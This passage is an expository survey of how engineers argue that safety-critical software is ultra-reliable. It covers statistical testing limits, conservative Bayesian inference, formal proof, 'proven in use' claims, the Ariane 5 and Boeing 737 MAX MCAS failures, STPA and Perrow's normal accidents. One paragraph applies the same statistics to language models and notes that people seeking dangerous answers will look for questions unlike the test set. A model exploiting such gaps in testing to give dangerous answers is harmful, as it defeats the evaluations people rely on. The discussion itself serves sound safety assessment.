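Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence, such as a development method's good record, could justify such strong initial confidence. If an assessor starts out ignorant of how often the method works, and it has succeeded on all n previous projects, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Reaching 99.9% would take about 1,000 projects, all similar to the new one. A project counts as a success only if its product was ultra-reliable, which nobody can know until it has been in service for a very long time.

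Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. This works for failures caused by broken components, but engineers usually derive the model from the design, so it leaves out whatever the designers overlooked. If the system uses several versions of a program, engineers also need to know how often the versions fail together.

Engineers can also change a trusted product in small steps and check that each version is reliable in use. Steel structures and engines have become very reliable this way. In software, however, a small change can have large effects, and in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

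Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. They concluded that engineers who built an ultra-reliable program wouldn't know it until after a great deal of use. They especially criticized DO-178B, the aviation industry's guidance on software. It recommends careful development practices but sets no failure rate, because no method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. In their view, this amounted to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting other evidence that was insufficient to show it.

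Daniels and Tudor reply that the practices have worked. By 2021, after nearly 30 years and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to this guidance failed to meet its requirements.

The rule of three can turn this record into an upper limit on the rate of losses. At 50 million flight hours a year, 30 years is 1.5 billion hours, and no losses in that time would put the rate below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with 95% confidence. This is impressive, especially as it covers all the software on each aircraft. The limit should be somewhat higher, though, because few aircraft carried such software in the early years. It also leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. Finally, it describes the average of many programs over three decades, but a regulator has to decide about one new program before it flies.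 The record is good evidence for the development practices, but a new program may differ from its predecessors in some way that matters.

### Testing faster than real time

Some systems run slowly enough in service that testers can run them much faster. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take if each input needed 0.1 seconds, again for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission.

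| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that makes one decision a month could therefore be tested to this level in a few weeks. But engineers can't slow down a flight computer to make it easier to test. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, and testers have to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

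Computers have become much cheaper since then. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and agreed that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The limit is then how far the test can be trusted. The equipment that feeds inputs to the program may not reproduce real conditions, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, may miss failures. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the oracle cannot detect a serious kind of failure, even a trillion tests with no detected failures can't remove that doubt.

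They also objected to the common misreading that their work set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, often given as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had proposed no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply one to everything from a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code to an air traffic control network.

For very small programs, testers may be able to try every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in service that ran at 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and at that rate a 32-core computer could test all of them in under four hours. If every output is correct, testers don't need statistics to estimate the program's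 reliability.

Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as programs grow. One more 8-bit integer input would extend the test to 39 days, and another would extend it to 27 years. The program must also have no memory of earlier inputs, or testers would have to try every sequence of inputs. Ashmore accepts that many programs are unsuitable, but expects that much embedded software is small enough for millions of tests, which would be enough to claim a failure probability of around 10⁻⁶ per demand.

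### Evidence that a program is fault-free

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s led British researchers to look for a more careful way to combine judgment with tests. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that the software-based protection system was originally allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system deserved more credit than it had received. The regulators accepted the software at that level based on its development and analysis. Extensive testing supported the figure only after the reactor was licensed.

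Some people at the time reasoned that if they were fairly sure a system's failure probability was below one in 10,000, they could safely claim one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such an argument is ever valid. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and says nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly one in 100,000 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, which is ten times the claimed one in 1,000.

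In general, if the expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is at most y, the worst case is

chance of failure on the next demand = x + y − xy

So the expert can claim one in 1,000 on judgment alone only if their doubt is below one in 1,000, however strong the original claim was. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. It uses only one or two beliefs from each expert, which is about all most experts can give, and assumes the worst about everything else.

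The method becomes more useful once there are test results, because a system that always fails would not survive testing. Suppose an assessor believes that a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, and the program then handles 4,602 realistic demands without failing. On their own, these tests would support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence.

The assessor knows nothing about how often the program fails if it has a fault, and so looks for the most dangerous possibility. A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up in the tests. One that causes a failure in a million demands could easily have escaped them, but adds little risk. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 4,400 demands. Such a fault had a 35% chance of escaping, so the probability that the program has it falls from 10% to

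(0.1 × 0.35) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35) ≈ 3.8%

The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most 3.8% × 1/4,400, or about 1 in 117,000. An assessor who ignored the possibility that the program was fault-free and gave every failure probability equal weight would have estimated this chance at about 1 in 4,600. If the initial belief that the program was fault-free had been 50% instead of 90%, the worst case would have been about 1 in 16,500.

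This is a large gain from a plausible belief, but the belief needs evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice naturally provides it. Practices such as code review and static analysis aim to leave no bugs, so they are better evidence that a program has no bugs than that it has a particular failure rate. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, develops ways to justify a claim of no bugs from tests, development records and formal proofs, but concedes that some of the results are very conservative.

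### Formal proof

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is the most direct evidence that the program has no faults. The proof covers every input, including ones no tester would think of, so the rule of three does not apply.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on a proof that a program is correct. First, the proof may contain a mistake, or the software that produced or checked it may have a bug. If a proof turns out to be wrong, the program's failure rate could be anything. They expected better tools to reduce this problem. Their more fundamental objection was that a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Bridge builders allow for such gaps with safety margins, but software has no obvious equivalent, because its failures usually come from an unexpected combination of events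 rather than too much load.

Formal verification tools have improved a great deal. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 experiment in which engineers planted 48 errors in six automotive functions. Human reviewers, an established software tool and a newer tool based on formal methods each found all 48. The newer tool also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and was 60 to 80% faster. Tudor works for the company that makes it, so an independent repetition would be more convincing. The greater speed makes proof practical for ordinary projects, but the experiment does not measure how often a program with a completed proof still fails. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting that information.

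A correct proof also doesn't show that the requirements are right. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. A contributing factor was that the software delayed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop, until both main landing gear legs registered weight. The software was following its requirements, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded. Daniels and Tudor consider requirements the weak point in aviation software and want most of the effort to go into them. Formal languages can expose ambiguous or contradictory requirements, but people still have to anticipate situations such as an aircraft landing with weight on only one leg.

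### Disputes over "proven in use"

Some suppliers want to rely on the record of software already in use instead of proof or special tests. Annex D of the IEC 61508 standard lists how many failure-free hours or demands such a claim needs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say that developers often want to "put in the numbers" from their records and read off a safety integrity level.

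In their example, a client wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system. The function has to meet SIL 3, so it must fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The client has logs of 100 million hours without a failure of this function, more than twice the 46 million needed for 99% confidence.

Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the calculation is valid only under strict conditions:

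- The software's inputs in the new use must follow the same distribution as in the old one.
- Someone must have noticed and recorded every failure.
- The chance of failure must stay constant and must not depend on what happened earlier.

Small differences can break the first condition. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but comes up once every 1,000 hours in the new one, the software will fail once every 1,000 hours, however good its past record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

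Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, argues that the natural unit for statistics on an operating system is everything that happens between switching it on and switching it off, because the system keeps information from one moment to the next. No such sequence is likely to occur twice. Ladkin infers that the same sequences would have to recur in the new use for the client's approach to work, which is implausible, and calls the approach close to infeasible. Annex D, however, describes it as particularly suitable for operating systems.

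Requiring the new inputs to repeat the old ones seems too strict if both come from the same distribution. Similarly, an opinion poll can predict an election without interviewing every voter if the sample and the voters come from the same population. But the client still has to show that the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, which is very hard when nobody can describe the distribution of either.

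Daniels and Tudor reject most such statistics because a program's past can change its chance of failing. For example, if a 16-bit counter goes up by one each time a program runs, the program may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. They accept the calculation only in special cases, such as a simple interlock with no memory. Ladkin and Littlewood would accept it for more systems, especially protection systems that return to the same starting state after each demand. Both sides agree that the operating-system client is wrong.

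Refusing to give software any failure rate can also misdirect engineers. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with a probability of 10⁻² and C with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, so that it drops out of the calculation. C then looks like the only problem. But if the evidence justifies only 10⁻² for the software, A and B fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴ (if they are independent), ten times as often as C. Even a rough estimate for the software would show that the engineers should be working on A and B.

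### Fixing faults before they cause an accident

Bishop asks whether the software needs to be ultra-reliable at all. If an aircraft had 100 critical systems, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour as shown by flight testing, and every failure caused a crash, the world's jets would crash about 500,000 times a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was around 40 a year, from all causes. This may be partly because the software is much more reliable than the tests can show. But most failures also don't cause accidents, because backups and pilots deal with them. Engineers can also fix a fault after it first appears.

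Let N be the number of dangerous faults, p_fix the chance that engineers successfully fix a fault after it causes a failure, and p_acc the chance that a failure causes an accident. Each fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone, so over the life of the fleet

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula. If the fleet stops flying after each failure until the attempted fix is complete, a frequent fault causes as many failures as a rare one, but sooner.

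In Bishop's example, a fleet of aircraft has one dangerous fault. Each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a fix and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, so the expected totals are 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempted fix takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop divides this by the fleet's operating hours over five years of sales and gets 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. (The fleet formula in the paper gives half as many operating hours as Bishop uses, which would double the rate.) Without any fixes, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour.

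One difficulty is that nobody knows N. With ten dangerous faults instead of one, the expected number of accidents is ten times higher, and showing that there is only one is not much easier than showing that there are none. The model also assumes that fixes don't introduce new faults. Moreover, the average doesn't show that the risk falls mainly on early users. The accident rate in the example starts at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit, and with the three-month delay the failures are concentrated in roughly the first ten months of sales. Bishop acknowledges that early users could be in greater danger and that regulators don't currently accept such an argument. The argument may be more acceptable as a second line of defence, in case a claim that the software has no dangerous faults turns out to be wrong.

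A developer can reduce the danger by putting fewer units into service during a trial period, as Bishop suggests. Littlewood and Strigini similarly proposed in 2011 that some systems could start with a looser requirement, openly justified as a risk society is willing to take. Each period without failures then strengthens the case for a larger fleet.

But slow growth doesn't necessarily make a failure less likely. Under the flat prior, the chance of going from 100,000 clean hours to 100 million without a failure is 1 in 1,000, whether the developer gets there in one step or in fifty. The chance would be much higher if the program were likely to be fault-free. Growing slowly can mean that fewer units are in use when the first failure happens, and that there is time to stop and repair the others. Gradual deployment therefore works well when the first failure is likely to be survivable. In Bishop's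 example, engineers expect to see ten failures before they have fixed the fault, but they couldn't learn from the first one if it were irrecoverable.

### Road miles and rare answers from language models

Automated cars have a much easier target than flight computers, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 14 years to cover that distance. Daniels and Tudor cite *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of this question by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, as evidence of how much exposure such claims require.

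A larger fleet reaches the required mileage sooner, but it carries passengers before the evidence is complete. Developers can also count less serious crashes. If a certain kind of crash is 100 times as common as a death, three million miles are enough to compare how often automated cars and human drivers have that kind of crash. To draw a conclusion about deaths, developers must then assume that automated cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. The ratio may well differ, because automated cars make different mistakes. The miles are also driven with a particular version of the software on particular roads. After a major update or a move to a snowier city, it is debatable how many of the old miles still count.

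The same arithmetic applies to a language model that rarely gives a dangerous answer. Suppose testers collect 100,000 answers and none is dangerous. They can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. If the model then answers 100 million questions a day, it could still give almost 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To show with the same confidence that it would give fewer than one a day, the testers would need 300 million answers to realistic questions, none of them dangerous, and a reliable way to recognise every dangerous answer.

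Testers can try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. They can measure how likely a particular dangerous answer is for each test question, see how the highest of these probabilities grow as they add questions, and extend the trend to the number of questions expected in use. They can check the forecast against a larger sample, but only for rates high enough to show up in it. Butler and Finelli made the same point about their growth curves, which may be accurate at moderate reliabilities but wrong at very high ones. The forecast also depends on future questions resembling the test questions, and people trying to get a dangerous answer will look for questions that don't.

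## Why complex systems fail although their parts work

Most failure calculations start from a list of parts and their failure rates. Complex systems also fail because their requirements are wrong, because working parts interact in a way nobody foresaw, or because people don't respond as the designers assumed.

Reliability theory developed around random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so all its failures come from design errors, which the theory does not cover (Littlewood, 1996, *Evaluation of Software Dependability*). Design errors now matter more in hardware too, because the theory has helped engineers become good at controlling random failures.

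### Two computers with the same mistake

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the loss to a leftover piece of code that set off a cascade of failures. The code came from the older Ariane 4 and stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit. The guidance computer then shut down, as it was designed to do after an error.

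The designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, in which case a backup computer could take over. But the backup ran the same code on the same kind of data, and it had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. On Ariane 5's trajectory both computers were certain to fail, and adding more identical computers would not have helped. The code that failed served no purpose after lift-off, so switching it off then would have saved the rocket.

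Two programs that each work correctly alone can also fail when used together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a program from Lockheed Martin used imperial units and NASA's software expected metric ones.

### How Boeing classified a hazard on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model. In some conditions, they pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It activated when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up.

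Boeing's engineers recognized that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. They classified this hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the classification relied on several assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily notice the unwanted movement.
- They could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength.
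- They would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column.
- If the movement continued, they would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

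Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The tests included none of these, so the pilots had a much easier problem to diagnose.

The classification determined how much protection the design needed. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic failures, and a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing could therefore let MCAS act on one sensor, although the airplane had two. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators and NASA specialists, found that MCAS had neither sensor voting nor limits on its authority that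 matched the hazard. It adds that Boeing's own instructions called for trying to remove a hazard by design before relying on pilots.

Suppose a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to cope. Nobody had a way to check that figure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes when operating a particular design.

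According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during development and increased the maximum stabilizer movement per command to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same. But JATR found that the written safety assessment covered only an earlier version of the software requirements, which did not include the low-speed function.

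In a separate analysis, Boeing examined sensor failures across the whole airplane, but only in the worst case, with one angle-of-attack sensor lost and the other giving wrong readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore did not show that wrong readings from one sensor could now be dangerous by themselves.

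The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to a Boeing unit that certified designs on its behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The JATR team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing this work. The team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

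### Three flights with a faulty sensor reading

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

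On the airplane's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew got the same false reading. Each time they brought the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again five seconds later, and it did so more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few commands, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

In November the FAA told 737 MAX crews what a false reading could do and instructed them to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same problem used the switches. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric adjustments to the stabilizer, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds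 later MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died in the crash.

Three such flights are a tiny sample, but two of them crashed, a rate far above the one in 10,000 in the example. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and never matched Boeing's assumptions. The mistake was to assume that correcting the problem depended only on the pilots, when it also depended on the information they received in the cockpit.

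### What certification changed

Boeing revised MCAS to compare both sensors. An FAA official testified to Congress that MCAS does not act if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that otherwise it can act only once unless the problem has been completely resolved (Air101, 2019). On all three flights the sensors differed by about 20 degrees or more, so the comparison alone would have stopped MCAS.

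The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. Following an instruction in the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA emphasized in its 2024 guidance that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. If a design relies on pilots, the manufacturer should verify that the warnings appear, that pilots will recognize them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time.

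The guidance also says that failures classified individually as minor or major can be catastrophic when combined. But the analysis may assume that the crew will respond successfully if the warnings seem recognizable and the workload isn't excessive. That assumption now needs better support, although the calculation still uses a pilot success rate of 100%.

### Development assurance

Aviation usually guards against design errors through development assurance, a set of prescribed activities for finding mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA explains that they may not be able to list all the states of a highly integrated one. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing, and requires a stricter process the worse the possible failure is.

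For software, the current industry guidance is DO-178C. Its levels work as follows.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Level | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |
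| No safety effect | E | 0 | No coverage requirement |

No level comes with a measured failure rate. The grading also depends on engineers classifying the failure correctly. If they rate a catastrophic failure "major", they will apply a failure-rate limit 10,000 times too loose and may also require too little checking. In the MCAS case, the Indonesian report quoted by AirInsight found that the "major" rating did not require a more rigorous analysis.

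Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A, the equivalent guidance for whole aircraft systems, but JATR found many places where Boeing's process fell short. For example, Boeing recorded its assumptions separately from its requirements, with no obvious procedure for checking whether the assumptions still held after a design change. Boeing also applied the guidance only to the parts of the airplane that had changed, which made interactions with the unchanged parts easy to miss.

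The main objection to development assurance is that careful work does not establish a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the industrial standard IEC 61508 could not agree on what reliability they could claim after following its recommended practices. Some engineers thought that assigning probabilities to design errors wasted resources and invited self-deception. Others cited Littlewood and Strigini's own work on the limits of testing to defend certification without a measured rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is making a probabilistic claim about which will lead to fewer failures.

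Daniels and Tudor reported that no airliner had been lost because certified software failed to meet its requirements, a record that aviation's defenders can cite. Littlewood, a critic of the certification method, had also conceded in 1996 that catastrophic failures caused by software faults were "surprisingly rare".

The 737 MAX crashes do not count against this record, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. But we can't tell from the record which of the 71 objectives are responsible for it, since airliner software generally follows the same guidance and there is no comparison group.

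### Accidents as failures of control

To explain accidents in which no part fails, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a control problem. In her theory, an accident happens when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. A controller can be a computer, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, and it can give a harmful command if its picture of the process is wrong.

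The hazard analysis based on this theory is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, the commands each one can give, and the information it receives. Finally, they consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to MCAS's nose-down command.

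| Way a command can be unsafe | Example from MCAS |
| --- | --- |
| It is missing when needed | The nose keeps rising and the airplane approaches a stall |
| It comes when it shouldn't | MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again five seconds after the pilots correct it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Repeated commands move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to hold the nose up |

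Finally, analysts ask why a controller might give each unsafe command. MCAS could receive a false angle reading from its one sensor. Pilots could misread the situation because several alerts went off together. They could also be unaware that MCAS existed, since Boeing had removed it from the draft operating manual. Analysts ask the same question about the regulator, whose certification documents did not describe the limits of MCAS's authority.

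The traditional alternative is a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the failures are independent, analysts can use their probabilities to calculate the probability of the event. A fault tree can include a bad requirement or a confused pilot, but only if the analyst thinks of it. For MCAS, an analyst using a fault tree could have correctly calculated how often a sensor would fail and still not have foreseen the crashes, because the analyst would have assumed that the pilots would cope.

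Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods do. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) reports comparisons in which STPA found every cause that the older methods had found, plus others, often involving software or no broken part. In some cases, a real accident had happened that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. Leveson also describes an analysis of an American missile defence system that found so many ways to launch a missile inadvertently that the government delayed deployment by six months to deal with them.

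These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from people who developed or promote the method. Finding more causes also doesn't necessarily prevent accidents, and the MCAS table is easy to fill in after the crashes. STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson considers this an advantage because she thinks probabilities for software and human decisions are usually guesses, but without them engineers can't use STPA to check whether a design meets a risk budget. Engineers who need a probability would have to use both kinds of analysis, and should probably start with STPA, since a calculation can't include a cause that nobody has identified.

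### Are accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people design and run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody expects or understands at the time. They also have tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for people to intervene.

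Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make a complex system less safe by adding interactions. He also saw a conflict in managing such systems, because operators must be free to improvise when interactions are unexpected, but tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that seemed to have avoided such failures. Their examples of "high-reliability organizations" included American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations trained constantly, had people check each other's work, and encouraged staff to report mistakes. Routine work followed a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This is an answer to Perrow's management conflict, because the same organization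 can switch between centralized and decentralized control.

Both theories are hard to test. Perrow doesn't say how often accidents will happen, so even 1,000 years of safe operation at a plant wouldn't disprove the claim that an accident is inevitable. Littlewood noted in 1996 that there was no satisfactory measure of software complexity, or even an agreed way to decide which of two systems was more complex. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that had succeeded, and some of those may just have been lucky. Leveson and several colleagues objected that these organizations had more slack than the systems Perrow's theory describes. For example, a carrier can wave off a landing, and controllers can keep airplanes on the ground.

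The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had strong reasons to avoid accidents, plenty of money and strict discipline, so this should have been a favourable case for high reliability. Sagan found many more close calls than the clean public record suggested and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Still, none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear detonation, so the evidence that the system was more dangerous than it looked is stronger than the evidence that an accident was inevitable.

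The MAX crashes partly support each theory. A single bad sensor reading caused several misleading alerts and a series of nose-down commands within minutes, much as Perrow would expect. But the accidents were not inevitable, because Boeing had already identified unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard, and comparing two sensors would have prevented both crashes.

The case also shows the value of reporting mistakes. After the first Lion Air flight, the captain reported the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The airline did not treat the flight as a serious incident, and the airplane took off again the next morning. An organization like those the Berkeley group described might have grounded it.

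### The chance that the analysis is wrong

If an analysis can leave out the most important cause of failure, its result can't be the whole probability of failure. Ord and colleagues turn this observation into a calculation. An expert who reports a probability of one in a billion is really giving the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one has to add the case in which it isn't:

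P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and that if it is, failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Halving the chance of a flaw would therefore almost halve the total, while improving the design from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change it.

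A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives are at stake. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw in the argument.

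Experts can also leave something important out of a model, even in a field they know well. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The second number, the chance of failure if the analysis is flawed, is much harder to defend, and the result depends heavily on it.

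| Chance of failure if the analysis is flawed | Total, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a million | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety argument relied partly on the Earth's survival. Observers would find that the Earth had survived however dangerous collisions like the RHIC's were. When they corrected the error, the estimated upper limit on the risk fell to 10⁻¹² per year. So the calculation is stronger evidence that 10⁻⁹ is not yet justified than that the true risk is 10⁻⁶.

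Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. It could lower a moderate estimate, but one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that no argument can ever be certain, so the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their own argument could also be wrong, but even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate in the example from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

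One could also object that calculating with invented numbers has little point. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger launch decision with decisions about AI, replies that the Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. Rough expert judgments may be all people have when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva might create a black hole, physicists gave three arguments that it was safe. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the first argument fails,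 the second and third may still hold. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The risk may well be tiny, but no set of arguments is reliable enough to support that number.

Operation without failure also reduces the doubt, except for a system that can be used only once. If an aircraft system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw runs for 10,000 hours without failing, the worst-case flaw adds less than 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the calculated 10⁻⁹. The total is about 38 times the calculated figure, instead of 1,000 times.

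### Predicted and observed failure rates

A few systems have had enough accidents to compare with the predictions. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

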